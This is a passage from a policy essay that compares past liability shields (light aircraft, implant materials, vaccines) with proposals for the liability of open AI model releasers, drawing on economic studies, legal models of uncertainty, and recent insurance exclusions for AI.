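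The six experts GAO consulted said liability played a large part in the decline, but they rated the price of new planes as the biggest cause. Liability had helped raise that price. Three of the six were officials of aviation associations, including the manufacturers' own, and they were giving opinions rather than estimates. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, go further and attribute a 90% fall in sales to liability expenses. If they are right, the recession and the glut of used planes contributed little. Tarry and Truitt more plausibly conclude that liability was not the most important cause but made the decline deeper and perhaps longer.

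### The General Aviation Revitalization Act

President Clinton signed the General Aviation Revitalization Act in August 1994. The act bars suits against the manufacturer over accidents that happen more than 18 years after the plane's first delivery. It covers aircraft certified for fewer than 20 passengers, unless they were flying a scheduled passenger service. Each replacement part has its own 18-year period, so the victim of a crash in a 40-year-old plane can still sue the maker of its two-year-old engine.

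The Act lets people sue over older planes in four situations:

- The manufacturer knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or withheld required information from it, about a problem that led to the harm.
- The victim was a patient travelling for emergency treatment.
- The victim was not aboard the plane.
- The manufacturer had given a written warranty that still applied.

In his *Statement on Signing the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*, Clinton described the Act as protecting manufacturers once an aircraft had "established a lengthy record of operational safety". The FAA approves every design and requires yearly inspections, so Congress thought a serious defect would usually appear within 18 years. Congress also gave weight to the views of pilots, who were the most likely victims. According to AOPA, 92% of them supported the Act. Congress let patients and people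 on the ground, who had not accepted the limit, keep their right to sue.

Critics pointed to the Beech Bonanza, a popular plane with a V-shaped tail. About 250 had broken up in the air, killing more than 500 people. In 1956, a government investigator recommended redesigning the tail. Two years later, an internal Beech study found that a conventional tail would cost about $1,047 more per plane. Beech denied any defect and won every suit until the 1980s, when an Alabama jury blamed the tail for a pilot's death. Beech corrected the design only after that case and another prominent crash, more than 25 years after the first warnings. Rodriguez replies that the Act's exception for misleading the FAA would probably have allowed suits over such conduct. That is likely, but the families would have had to prove what Beech knew and withheld.

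### What recovered after 1994

GAO's audit found a strong recovery in manufacturing and a weaker one in flying.

| | Before or at the Act | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft shipped | 928 in 1994 | 2,816 in 2000 |
| Average price of a new piston plane | $162,000 in 1994 | $220,000 in 1999, up 25% after inflation |
| Open suits against one large manufacturer | About 900 in the early 1980s | About 80 in 2001 |
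| Private pilots | About 284,000 in 1994 | Down 13% by 1998, then up about 5% by 2000 |

Cessna had promised to make small planes again if the Act passed. It reopened its single-engine lines in 1996 and had shipped 3,000 planes by the time of the audit. This is good evidence that liability had affected its decision to stop making them. But state and local governments had also offered it free land, tax relief, subsidised training and $20 million in cash. GAO's experts rated the Act as the main reason for the manufacturing recovery but also credited a strong economy and a new system of shared jet ownership.

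Buyers did not get the lower prices Congress had hoped for, though manufacturers said the new planes were more advanced. Insurance premiums stabilised for manufacturers but in some cases tripled for repair shops and businesses that rented out planes or trained pilots. Rodriguez reports that injured people's lawyers had turned to suing these businesses, which the Act often did not protect.

Shipments never returned to their old level. AOPA's *Aircraft market steady in 2025* (2026) reports 3,230 airplane deliveries in 2025, less than a fifth of the 1978 total. Of these, 1,782 were piston planes. Manufacturers can still be sued during a plane's first 18 years, but the gap suggests that much of the lost demand had little to do with liability.

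### The effect on pilots

General aviation accidents fell from 10.67 per 100,000 flight hours in 1983 to 6.56 in 2002, although opponents of the Act had predicted more deaths. The rate was already falling before 1994, so this trend alone is weak evidence about the Act's effect.

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok isolated the Act's effect on moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. If an injured pilot or the pilot's family can recover money from the manufacturer, the pilot has slightly less reason to avoid a crash. A change in liability usually alters both the manufacturer's and the customer's behaviour, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

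The 18-year cutoff makes it possible to separate the behavior of owners and pilots from the decisions of manufacturers. A manufacturer makes its main safety decisions when it designs a model, and it can do little about a particular plane as it nears 18 years old. After 1994, an owner could sue the manufacturer over a 17-year-old plane but not over a 19-year-old plane of the same design. If accidents change when planes pass 18, and nothing else about the planes changes suddenly at that age, the likely reason is that owners and pilots are behaving differently.

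Helland and Tabarrok describe their method most fully in a 2008 working paper. They sampled 20,000 planes from federal aircraft and accident records for 1982 to 2003. They then compared planes over and under 18 years old before and after the Act, adjusting for the model, the year of manufacture, the calendar year and the gradual effects of age. In that paper, they found that accidents fell by 11.2% when manufacturers' liability ended. The estimate in the published version was 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary on Marginal Revolution, an economics blog. About seven planes in 1,000 had an accident each year, so either estimate amounts to roughly one fewer accident per 1,000 planes a year.

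Several checks support the result. About 70% of planes were already over 18 in 1994 and lost coverage at once, so some other change that year might explain the fall. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at planes that turned 18 after the Act, in different years, and found a fall of 11.6%. The effect disappeared when they pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987. A direct comparison of 17- and 19-year-old planes gave a fall of about 15%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

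Owners retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night, when crashes are more often fatal. To study precautions such as seat belts, Helland and Tabarrok used accidents that investigators had blamed on weather alone, since careful and careless pilots should be about equally likely to have them. In these accidents, pilots of planes not covered by manufacturer liability were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed flight plans and had the plane inspected within the past year.

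In the working paper, the fall in accidents was concentrated in minor ones, where money matters more relative to the danger. This would help explain why the prospect of compensation might influence even people who could die in a crash. But the paper's estimate that minor accidents almost vanished was too large to be believable, as Helland and Tabarrok acknowledged, and the published study found fewer major accidents too.

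### Old planes and released models

A group that published model weights three years ago is in much the same position as Cessna in 1986. Even if it stopped releasing models, it could still be sued over existing copies. Making it pay damages may compensate victims but cannot improve the testing it did before release. This is an argument for limiting suits over old releases, as some AI proposals do. The Act's treatment of replacement parts also suggests a rule for derivative models: whoever fine-tunes a model would be liable for the change, and a new time limit would start on the date of that change.

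An 18-year limit would do little for releasers, however, because people replace models much sooner than they replace planes. A limit of two or three years would help them more, but it would also weaken their reason to test before release. Helland and Tabarrok's study cannot show how much less they would test, because it deliberately examined planes whose designs the manufacturers had already settled.

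The comparison also fails when the person misusing a model is not the one who gets hurt. A pilot who skips an inspection may die in a crash. Someone who asks a medical model about their own dose also bears the risk, and might check the answer more carefully if they could not sue the model's developer. But a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers gains from harming others, so ending the releaser's liability would give that criminal no reason to take care. Helland and Tabarrok warn against applying their result to other products, since aviation is heavily regulated and owners have plenty of safety information.

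Congress drew the same distinction in 1994. People hurt on the ground in a plane crash can sue the manufacturer however old the plane is, and the hospital's patients are in a similar position. A law that copied the Act faithfully would protect releasers from some suits by their own users but leave them permanently exposed to suits by strangers whom those users harmed.

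## Suppliers of materials for medical implants

In the early 1990s, DuPont and several other large chemical companies stopped supplying makers of permanent medical implants. Among the cases where suppliers withdrew because of liability, this one most resembles the release of open models. DuPont sold a general-purpose material cheaply, and other companies decided what to make from it. When one of those companies went out of business, patients who had received its implants sued DuPont.

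### Vitek and DuPont

Vitek was the leading American maker of implants that replace the jaw joint. The FDA approved its product in 1983 and surgeons quickly adopted it, but several years later they noticed that implants were breaking up and patients were losing bone. In January 1990 the FDA advised Vitek to warn surgeons against using any more, and in June Vitek filed for bankruptcy. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that 2,300 people had claims on a $22 million settlement fund, which works out to less than $10,000 each.

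DuPont had supplied the Teflon in the implants and could pay far more. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, the economists Galasso and Luo (2019) count 651 suits against DuPont, involving 1,605 patients and their spouses in more than 40 states. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of Teflon, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. Defending the suits took ten years and cost over $40 million.

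No realistic price could have covered that. If DuPont earned $3,000 at five cents an implant, it supplied material for 60,000 implants and would have had to charge almost $670 for each. Lederle, by contrast, had covered its vaccine liability with a surcharge of $5.24 a dose.

DuPont won nearly all the lawsuits brought against it over implants containing its materials. Since the 1950s it had told medical customers that its materials were not made for medical use and that customers had to rely on their own medical judgment. Courts generally held that the supplier of a sound raw material did not have to check the safety of the finished device. *DuPont*, a report in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, records one loss, in which an Oregon court awarded Judy Hoyt $468,000 because DuPont had failed to warn consumers. By July 1994 DuPont said it had won 225 cases and was appealing its only loss.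 Galasso and Luo write that it eventually won every suit that went to trial, so the Oregon award was presumably overturned.

DuPont had already announced its withdrawal when the Oregon court ruled. It apparently decided to leave before it had lost a single case.

### The withdrawal

On 15 January 1993, DuPont wrote to its customers that it would stop selling materials for permanent implants within about a year, blaming the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with implant makers. Makers of temporary implants could still buy materials, but only directly from DuPont and under a contract that dealt with the risk. DuPont kept its policy for other medical devices the same.

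Women with breast implants brought similar suits against silicone suppliers, including General Electric and Union Carbide, and also sued Dow Corning, a leading maker of the implants. Dow Corning and Dow Chemical stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and they gave fear of product liability suits as their main reason. *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*, a summary by the insurer Medmarc, cites a report that put the share at 75%. Many of the suppliers that stayed required buyers to promise to cover their legal costs and to prove they had insurance for this. The suppliers that left lost almost no revenue, because sales of polymers for implants equaled only 0.005% of sales to other industries.

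People disagreed about whether the loss of suppliers harmed patients. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing, recorded in *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1997* (1997), the surgeon Neil Kahanovitz testified that at least 14 suppliers had left and that patients might lose limbs if more followed. Representative Jerrold Nadler asked whether the industry was raising a false alarm. He produced a letter in which the FDA said that new silicone suppliers had replaced Dow Corning and that "we have not had a shortage or withdrawal of critical products."

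The letter is good evidence that existing silicone products stayed available. But the FDA admitted in the letter that companies did not have to report when they dropped a device, and the agency could not count devices that nobody had developed. Manufacturers had told a Senate hearing in 1994 that they were stockpiling materials and diverting money from research to the search for new sources.

### The fall in implant patents

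Galasso and Luo used patent records to test whether implant invention fell after Vitek's bankruptcy. Their data covered 46,645 American medical device patents applied for from 1985 to 1995, which the patent office had sorted into about 2,700 narrow categories. They counted a category as implants if at least 80% of its patents mentioned implants. They left out jaw and breast implants, since failures and lawsuits there could have discouraged inventors directly. Then they compared implant categories with other device categories before and after the bankruptcy.

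Before 1990, implant categories averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than other categories. From 1990, the other categories averaged 2.06 a year, so implant categories would have averaged 1.54 if the gap had stayed the same. Their actual average was 0.56 lower, a shortfall of 36%. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. The shortfall then grew, and by 1995 it was about four times its initial size.

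Galasso and Luo compared American firms with foreign ones to rule out the possibilities that patients had lost interest in implants or that implant makers feared suits against themselves. Foreign firms selling in the United States faced the same patients and courts, but they could buy materials more easily from suppliers outside the country. Their implant patents fell by about 0.11 a year in each category, relative to other devices, while those of American firms fell by a further 0.34. Hospital records also showed no significant drop in implant operations compared with other procedures.

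The timing fits less well, because the decline began in 1990, before Dow left in 1992 and DuPont in 1993. Suppliers may have become harder to deal with before they left, or American implant makers may have worried about their own liability. The foreign comparison doesn't fully rule out the second possibility, because foreign firms probably sold a smaller share of their implants in the United States and so had less to fear from American juries. The supply problem is still the best explanation for most of the decline, because implant makers complained far more about materials than about lawsuits or demand.

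The fall affected firms of every size. It ranged from about 18% among the six firms with the most patents to about 38% among all firms with more than 40 patents. The number of most frequently cited patents fell too, so the suits did not deter only trivial inventions.

The suppliers' own research did not decline. Patenting of the polymers used in implants did not fall relative to other chemical patenting, and neither did DuPont's patenting. Other industries bought nearly all of these materials, so DuPont had as much reason as before to improve them. Looking only at the companies being sued would therefore have suggested that liability had no effect on innovation.

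### The estimated loss

Galasso and Luo estimated that missing devices caused a loss of at least $4.1 billion a year. They combined the drop in applications to the FDA for the riskiest class of implants, which was about half, with other economists' estimates of how much patients, hospitals and manufacturers gain when doctors have one more device to choose from. This gave a total loss of $11.9 billion a year for pacemakers, cardiac catheters, artificial hips and artificial knees. They got the $4.1 billion figure by assuming that only a fifth of hospitals would have considered each new device.

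They call these figures illustrative, and even the lower one is shaky. It does not fully subtract the injuries that the missing devices might have caused. It uses estimates of the value of a new device from 2009 to 2015. About 70% of it comes from cardiac catheters, which doctors normally remove after the procedure, whereas DuPont's ban covered permanent implants. The evidence that liability reduced implant innovation is much stronger than the evidence about how much value was lost.

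### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

For several years, Congress considered bills to protect suppliers. President Clinton vetoed one in 1996 as part of a larger bill. The Office of Management and Budget's *H.R. 872* (1998) explains that he objected because it would have protected even suppliers who knew, or should have known, of the danger. He signed a revised version in August 1998.

The U.S. Congress' *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998) protects companies that supply raw materials or parts for implants. An injured patient can recover damages from a supplier only in limited circumstances:

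- The supplier also made the implant.
- The supplier also sold the finished implant.
- The material did not match the contract or the agreed specifications.

A supplier can also be liable if it belongs to the same corporate group as a maker or seller that cannot pay. The Act does not cover claims over silicone-gel breast implants, although many of the suits had been about those implants.

Courts had usually sided with suppliers already, so the Act's procedure mattered as much as its protection from liability. A supplier can ask the judge to dismiss it from the case at the start, before the expensive exchange of documents. A court can bring the supplier back into the case after the verdict if the supplier's negligence helped cause the injury. In *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, Clinton (1998) described suppliers who had never been found liable but feared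 that their legal costs would far outweigh their profits. Congress wrote more cautiously that courts had "very rarely" held suppliers liable.

Suppliers invoked the Act in five cases over its first 18 years and won them all. Four or five years after the Act passed, implant patents by American firms returned to their earlier level relative to patents for other devices. They did not then rise above that level, so the inventions missing from the 1990s seem to have been lost rather than postponed.

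The Act probably helped, but the recovery is weaker evidence than the original fall, because implant makers had spent those years finding new materials and offering suppliers better contracts. Galasso and Luo do not claim to have separated these causes. The Act also removed a protection for patients, who could no longer seek the rest of their compensation from a careful supplier if another company like Vitek went bankrupt.

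### Studies that found the opposite

Other research suggests that companies facing more liability usually innovate more. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared large American companies in the 1980s and found that those with higher product liability insurance costs spent more of their revenue on research. Galasso and Luo explain that liability makes new products more expensive to sell but also makes safer designs more valuable. Viscusi and Moore compared companies at one time, so their result may be partly because inventive companies make riskier products and therefore pay more for insurance.

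Galasso and Luo's own 2017 study avoids some of this difficulty because it tracked the effects of changes in the law. When some states made it harder to sue doctors for malpractice, medical device patents fell in those states compared with others, apparently because doctors had less reason to want devices that prevented injuries. The doctors used the devices, so the closest equivalent in AI would be liability for a clinic that uses a model. A clinic that had to pay damages for a wrong dose might look harder for a model that rarely makes dosing errors.

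*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examined suits against the device makers themselves. It followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020, through 37 groups of lawsuits containing 215,483 cases. Without active suits, a company had about a 37% chance each year of submitting a new product to the FDA in the categories concerned. While suits were under way, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. The drop was about half as large for rivals in the same category.

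The effect did not spread to the companies' other products, even closely related ones, and their patenting did not fall. The rate of new products returned to its old level about two years after the suits ended. But the average group of suits lasted seven years, a long time for patients to wait for a better device.

Part of the delay was for legal rather than engineering reasons. Lawyers advise companies to be cautious about introducing a safer design during a lawsuit, because it gives the other side evidence that the old design was defective. An open releaser might hesitate to publish a safer version of a model for the same reason.

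The devices became safer. Products introduced during and after the suits had fewer reported deaths and injuries, and these made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Companies were also more likely to patent safety improvements while the suits continued. Galasso and Luo had no figures on how many patients used each device. Lower sales could therefore explain some of the fall in reports, but would not alone explain why a smaller share were serious.

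Galasso and Luo also found that publicity attracts suits. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let manufacturers report problems with about 100 types of device to a database that it did not publish. Companies with more public reports faced more suits, while reports in the hidden database made no difference. Developers who publish detailed accounts of their models' failures may also attract suits, much as those who listed their training data risked copyright suits.

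The two economists who found the 36% fall conclude from the whole literature that American product liability does not substantially chill innovation. That is reasonable for large manufacturers with valuable products to defend, but less reassuring for a startup with one model, which could not easily wait seven years for the lawsuits against it to end.

### How far open models fit the pattern

The implant case differs from the others mainly in who was sued. DuPont had almost nothing to gain from implants, while the device makers in the later study depended on the products at issue. Galasso and Luo suggest three conditions under which liability is likely to reduce innovation by a supplier's customers.

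| Condition | Implant materials | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| A large supplier can leave the risky market at little cost | Implants were a tiny part of DuPont's sales | Largely true of Meta, but not of a startup whose only product is its model |
| Many customers are small and could go bankrupt | Vitek did | True of many startups and hobbyists who adapt models |
| Supplier and customers cannot easily agree in advance who will pay | Contracts often cost more than the sales were worth | Even harder, since releasers often do not know who has downloaded a model |

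Large companies that release open models therefore meet all three conditions fairly well. University groups meet the last two, but they are much less like DuPont because publishing the model may be the main purpose of their work.

Price is another difference. In Galasso and Luo's model of a supplier, the most any buyer would pay for a unit is 1, and the supplier's expected liability per unit is *l*, which includes legal costs and the burden of uncertainty. The supplier earns *p* − *l* on each unit sold at price *p*. Its most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2, so it passes half of any increase in liability on to buyers. When *l* exceeds 1, no buyer will pay enough to cover the liability, so the supplier leaves the market.

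An open releaser charges a price *p* of zero, so it loses the expected liability *l* on every download, however small *l* is. If money were the only motive, nobody who faced any liability would publish weights. People do publish them under existing negligence law, so they must value something else, such as influence among developers for Meta or citations for a university. They will stop when expected liability outweighs that benefit. DuPont got little from selling to implant makers except a tiny part of its revenue, so its exit is a poor guide to how much liability would stop a releaser who wants people to use the model.

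If releasers did withdraw, they would cut off more people than DuPont did. DuPont could refuse implant makers and keep selling to everyone else, but a releaser cannot publish weights for everyone except the riskiest users. The closest it could come to DuPont's contracts for temporary implants is offering an API, which would deny the weights to harmless users too.

Users of open models would have better substitutes than the implant makers had. People can keep copying a model after its developer stops releasing new ones, whereas a stock of polymer runs out. Congress also found in 1998 that foreign suppliers were refusing to sell materials for certain American devices, but an American startup can download a Chinese model today. A withdrawal by American companies alone would therefore probably damage later innovation less than DuPont's did, if foreign developers kept releasing comparable models.

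The 1998 Act would be harder to copy. Congress protected suppliers because they did not design or test the implants, and the companies that did had to show the FDA that the implants were safe. A group that trains a medical model has designed the part that recommends the dose, and often no regulator checks what others build with it. The Act's exception for materials that miss their specifications could still be useful. Under a similar rule, a releaser would be liable if its model did not perform as well as its published test results. Unless the law also required testing, though, releasers would be safest publishing no results.

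## Legal uncertainty or expected damages as the cause

All of these suppliers except the aircraft makers were reacting mainly to what courts or regulators might do. DuPont announced that it would withdraw from implants before it had lost a case. In the decade before two companies left the DTP market, four vaccine makers together spent only $3.8 million on settlements and lawyers. The Python Software Foundation warned that it might leave Europe over a law that had not yet passed. Only the aircraft makers had already paid claims large enough to explain closing a production line.

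Lawmakers who want open releasers to keep publishing therefore need to know whether releasers fear the damages themselves or doubt about the law.

### The release decision

A releaser weighs what it gains from publishing against what it might lose. It publishes if

V > sqD + sC + U

Here V is the value of the release to the releaser, s the chance of a lawsuit, q the chance of losing it, D the damages and C the cost of a defence. Expected damages are sqD, and expected defence costs are sC. U is an allowance that a cautious releaser adds because its lawyer cannot be sure of s and q. Galasso and Luo combine similar items in their model of a materials supplier, but they do not estimate how much each contributed to DuPont's decision.

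Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model is worth $50,000 to a university in citations and future grants. The university has tested the model properly. Its lawyer puts the chance of a serious suit at 2%, including suits over harm the model did not cause, and expects the university to lose one such suit in 20. Defending a suit would cost $1 million, and losing one would add $10 million in damages.

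Expected damages are 2% × 5% × $10 million, or $10,000, which would not stop the release. Expected defence costs add $20,000. But no court has decided a similar case, and the lawyer admits that the chance of losing could be as high as 20%. If the university plans for that figure, legal uncertainty adds $30,000 to its expected damages, raising them to $40,000. The total is then $60,000, and the university does not publish. It would have published if it had faced only the defence costs or only the legal uncertainty.

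The objection usually groups academics, startups and hobbyists together, but a university with money to lose would probably stop before a judgment-proof hobbyist did.

### Calfee and Craswell's model

The university could also respond to legal uncertainty by changing how much it tests. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) examined how people choose their level of care when they cannot tell what a court will require.

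Let x be the amount of care, c(x) its cost and L(x) the harm to expect at that level of care. F(x) is the chance that a court will later call the care insufficient. A person who cares only about money chooses x to minimise

c(x) + F(x)L(x)

Calfee and Craswell measure risk instead of care. In their version, people maximise the gain from taking a risk minus F(x)L(x), which leads to the same result.

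If everyone knows the legal standard and it matches the ideal level of care, people meet it exactly, because they pay for all the harm they cause if they fall short and nothing if they don't. When people are unsure of the standard, there is no sharp cutoff, and each extra bit of care makes liability somewhat less likely.

Developers may take too much care when extra testing lowers their chance of being found negligent. The university group in the opening example has already done $30,000 of worthwhile testing, which leaves $50,000 of expected harm. Another $5,000 of tests would prevent only $1,000 of harm, so they would be wasteful from society's point of view. But if those tests cut the chance that a court finds the group negligent from 20% to 5%, they save the group about $7,500 in expected damages, so the group runs them.

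Greater uncertainty about how courts will rule can lead to too little care. Suppose courts are so unpredictable that the original $30,000 of testing reduces the chance of a negligence finding only from 50% to 48%. The testing still halves the expected harm, from $100,000 to $50,000, but it lowers the group's expected damages by only $26,000, from $50,000 to $24,000. Because that saving is less than the cost of the tests, the group skips them, even though they would have reduced expected harm by $50,000.

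In general, people take too much care if, at the ideal level x*,

|F′(x*)| L(x*) > [1 − F(x*)] |L′(x*)|

The left side is what a person gains because extra care makes liability less likely, where F′ is the rate at which the chance of liability changes. The right side is the part of the reduction in harm that the person ignores because a court might not have held them liable anyway, where L′ is the rate at which expected harm changes.

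Calfee and Craswell's later simulations follow the same pattern. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, reprints one in which the ideal level of risk is 500 and courts on average set the limit there. People who know the limit almost exactly choose 497. When the possible limits have a standard deviation of 100, people choose 407, which is safer than ideal. At a standard deviation of 400 they choose the ideal level of 500, and at 1,000 they choose 626, which is too dangerous.

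Raskolnikov doubts that legal standards are so uncertain that courts would often punish perfect care and excuse people who had ignored the law. Lawyers usually agree about such clear cases even when the standard is vague. A releaser who expects to face a court is therefore more likely to take too much care than too little.

Large damages make excessive care more likely because avoiding liability saves more money. Risk aversion has the same effect. Calfee and Craswell also found that the problem disappears if negligent people pay only for the additional harm their negligence caused. Excessive care arises because liability jumps from nothing to full damages once care falls below the standard, so a university that narrowly misses the standard could owe the full $10 million.

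### From how carefully to whether at all

Calfee and Craswell did not study people who give up an activity, but Raskolnikov points out that their model easily produces this result. If even the best level of care leaves someone worse off than doing nothing, they do nothing. An open releaser can make a negligence finding less likely by testing more, but can rule it out only by keeping the weights private, so an overcautious releaser may not publish.

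Baker and Raskolnikov explain in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* why legal uncertainty may affect the decision whether to act more than it affects the level of care. Someone who falls far short of the law's demands is more likely to face enforcement, but nobody is rewarded for exceeding them. Greater uncertainty makes a large shortfall more likely, which lowers the payoff from acting. Changing the level of care recovers little of that loss, because the original level was already close to the best available.

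This result holds only if enforcers concentrate on the worst violations or penalties rise with the size of the violation. Otherwise, legal uncertainty can help or hurt people who are indifferent to risk. Suits against releasers probably meet the first condition, since lawyers prefer cases they expect to win, and punitive damages partly meet the second.

Baker and Raskolnikov would rather have lawmakers clarify what the law requires than how large the penalty is, because they found that doubt about the penalty does no comparable harm to people who are indifferent to risk. A small university is unlikely to be indifferent to the risk of a $10 million loss, though, so it might value clarity about both.

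### Tests that separate the causes

Caps on damages, affordable insurance and compute thresholds should lead developers to resume open release if expected damages deter them. If legal uncertainty deters them instead, clear definitions and safe harbours should work even if damages stay the same. Defence costs need their own remedy, such as letting a judge dismiss weak claims early.

The invented university shows how far these tests can be trusted. It publishes if its total cost is below $50,000.

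| | Expected damages | Defence costs | Allowance for doubt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Damages capped at $1 million | $1,000 | $20,000 | $3,000 | $24,000 |
| Chance of losing settled at 5% | $10,000 | $20,000 | None | $30,000 |
| Early dismissal, with defence costs of $200,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $30,000 | $44,000 |

Every remedy works, including the cap, even though damages alone would never have stopped the release. The cap works mainly because legal uncertainty deters less when the possible loss is smaller. Calfee and Craswell's model similarly implies that where uncertainty makes people too careful, courts can correct this by awarding less than the full harm. A recovery in releases after a legislature caps damages is therefore weak evidence that damages caused the decline.

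A recovery in open releases after a legislature clarifies the law is better evidence that legal uncertainty was the cause. Suppose damages were $100 million and everyone agreed that a university had a 5% chance of losing in court. Expected damages would be $5 million, and the university would still refuse to publish its model however clear the law was. If a precise legal definition leads developers to resume releasing models, it must have removed a doubt that was deterring them.

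Safe harbours and compute thresholds are harder to interpret. A safe harbour removes legal uncertainty, but it also lowers expected damages for those who qualify. A compute threshold exempts small releasers from the new law entirely, so it cannot show which part of the law would have deterred them.

Insurance provides another test. Insurers can usually price a large risk if they know how often claims occur. Franzoni (2025), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, reports that insurance often carries a loading of 30% to 40%. If that is a markup on expected claims, an insurer confident of the 5% figure would charge the university $39,000 to $42,000 to cover damages and defence, and the university would publish. An insurer that shared the lawyer's doubts would charge at least $78,000 or refuse to quote.

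### What the cases suggest

| Case | Most telling fact | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccine | Makers could not get affordable insurance, though claims later cost about $1.60 per person vaccinated | Doubt about the size of the risk |
| DTP vaccine | Lederle halved its liability surcharge when the compensation fund began | Damages and doubt together |
| Light aircraft | Cessna resumed production after Congress barred most suits over old planes | Damages and defence costs |
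| Implant materials | DuPont won the suits that went to trial but spent over $40 million | Defence costs |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The Python Software Foundation welcomed a clearer account of "commercial activity", though the maximum fine stayed the same | Doubt about whom the law covered |
| SB 1047 | The governor vetoed the bill | Untested |
| Meta's European exclusion | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation | Doubt, probably about privacy law |

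The aircraft case is the strongest evidence that the amount of liability matters. The 1994 Act did not clarify what counts as a defective design, and manufacturers remained liable for newer planes, yet Cessna resumed making small planes. The Act did make it easier to predict when a manufacturer would stop facing most suits over a plane, so legal uncertainty may have played a smaller part.

Expected damages don't explain DuPont's exit well. They were probably small, since courts usually sided with suppliers, and a cap on damages would not have saved DuPont the $40 million. Congress later provided for early dismissal, which suited the problem much better.

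Legal uncertainty and expected damages cannot be separated as causes in the DTP case, because the 1986 Act both limited what manufacturers might owe and made the amount more predictable. Either change could have reassured Lederle.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to testing the effect of legal clarity alone, but it concerns fines rather than damages, and the foundation only warned that it might leave. Lawmakers also went beyond clarifying the law by exempting open-source stewards from fines. In the industries that suppliers did leave, lawmakers never clarified the law while leaving damages and defence costs unchanged.

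The evidence therefore supports the claim that suppliers have left over suits they mostly won and over claims far larger than anything they had paid, which is narrower than the claim that uncertainty drives suppliers out. A cap on damages is a poor remedy for suits that a releaser would win anyway, and the cost of successfully defending a suit has received little attention in most of the debate over AI liability.

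### What insurers have done about AI

Businesses usually rely on general liability insurance to pay for injuries they cause to strangers. American insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from this coverage. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", some specialist insurers had adopted AI exclusions before the end of 2025. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for insurers, then issued three optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026.

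One of the three exclusions removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation. The third applies to product liability policies and would matter most to a startup that distributes a model. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion covering any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone.

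The law firm Jones Day expected insurers to adopt the standard wording widely because they rely heavily on Verisk's forms, according to its guide for policyholders, *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026). By July, Jergler (2026) reported growing interest among insurers in AI exclusions in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. In August, Rosanes (2026) counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. State-licensed insurers offered no product to replace the lost cover. The count does not show how many customers have lost cover, or whether any of them release models.

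Other insurers, including Munich Re and Armilla, sell AI cover separately. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now include AI explicitly in their main commercial policies. Testudo, a specialist startup, planned to insure companies that use other firms' generative AI against injury, property damage and copyright claims.

These insurance products are less useful to developers who release models openly. Big "I" reports that Testudo would not yet insure developers that sell their AI as a service or customise foundation models. Testudo explained that service developers already have cover under technology errors and omissions policies, which pay for a technology company's professional mistakes. A university or hobbyist may have no such policy.

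Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million to insure AI risks that other policies exclude, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It wants to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. This approach fits open release poorly, because a releaser cannot give an insurer control over models that strangers run on their own machines. A clinic that downloads a model could give an insurer control over its own copy, so insurance may develop for users of open models before it does for their publishers.

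The insurance exclusions fit the theory that uncertainty is the cause, since insurers have few past claims from which to estimate future ones. But insurers might also fear that one flaw in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once, which would be expensive even if they knew the probability. They may also exclude a risk from general policies so that they can charge for it separately. There seem to be no published quotes for insuring an open-weight release, which would be much better evidence than exclusions written for ordinary businesses.

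### Is every new rule uncertain?

Supporters of liability can reply that every new rule is uncertain until courts apply it. "Reasonable care" was vague when judges first used it, and it is still vague in many new situations. If uncertainty alone were enough to reject a liability rule, legislatures could never pass one, and the negligence law that already applies to releasers would have to be rejected too.

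This reply defeats the simplest form of the objection. Lawyers also tend to converge on a common reading of a vague standard, and Raskolnikov describes how case-by-case rulings gradually turn such a standard into something like a clear rule. Muchmore's *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* (2016) argues that a steady, moderate level of uncertainty is probably better than large swings between certainty and doubt.

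Muchmore warns that calls for legal certainty are often really about who should bear the costs. Opponents of a rule could show that they mainly want clarity by accepting a clear rule even if it was strict. Baker and Raskolnikov note that large companies sometimes do this. Open-source groups have seldom faced that choice, because the clearer wording they requested would usually also have exempted more of their members. For example, OpenSSF's proposed wording for the Cyber Resilience Act would have made the law both clearer and narrower.

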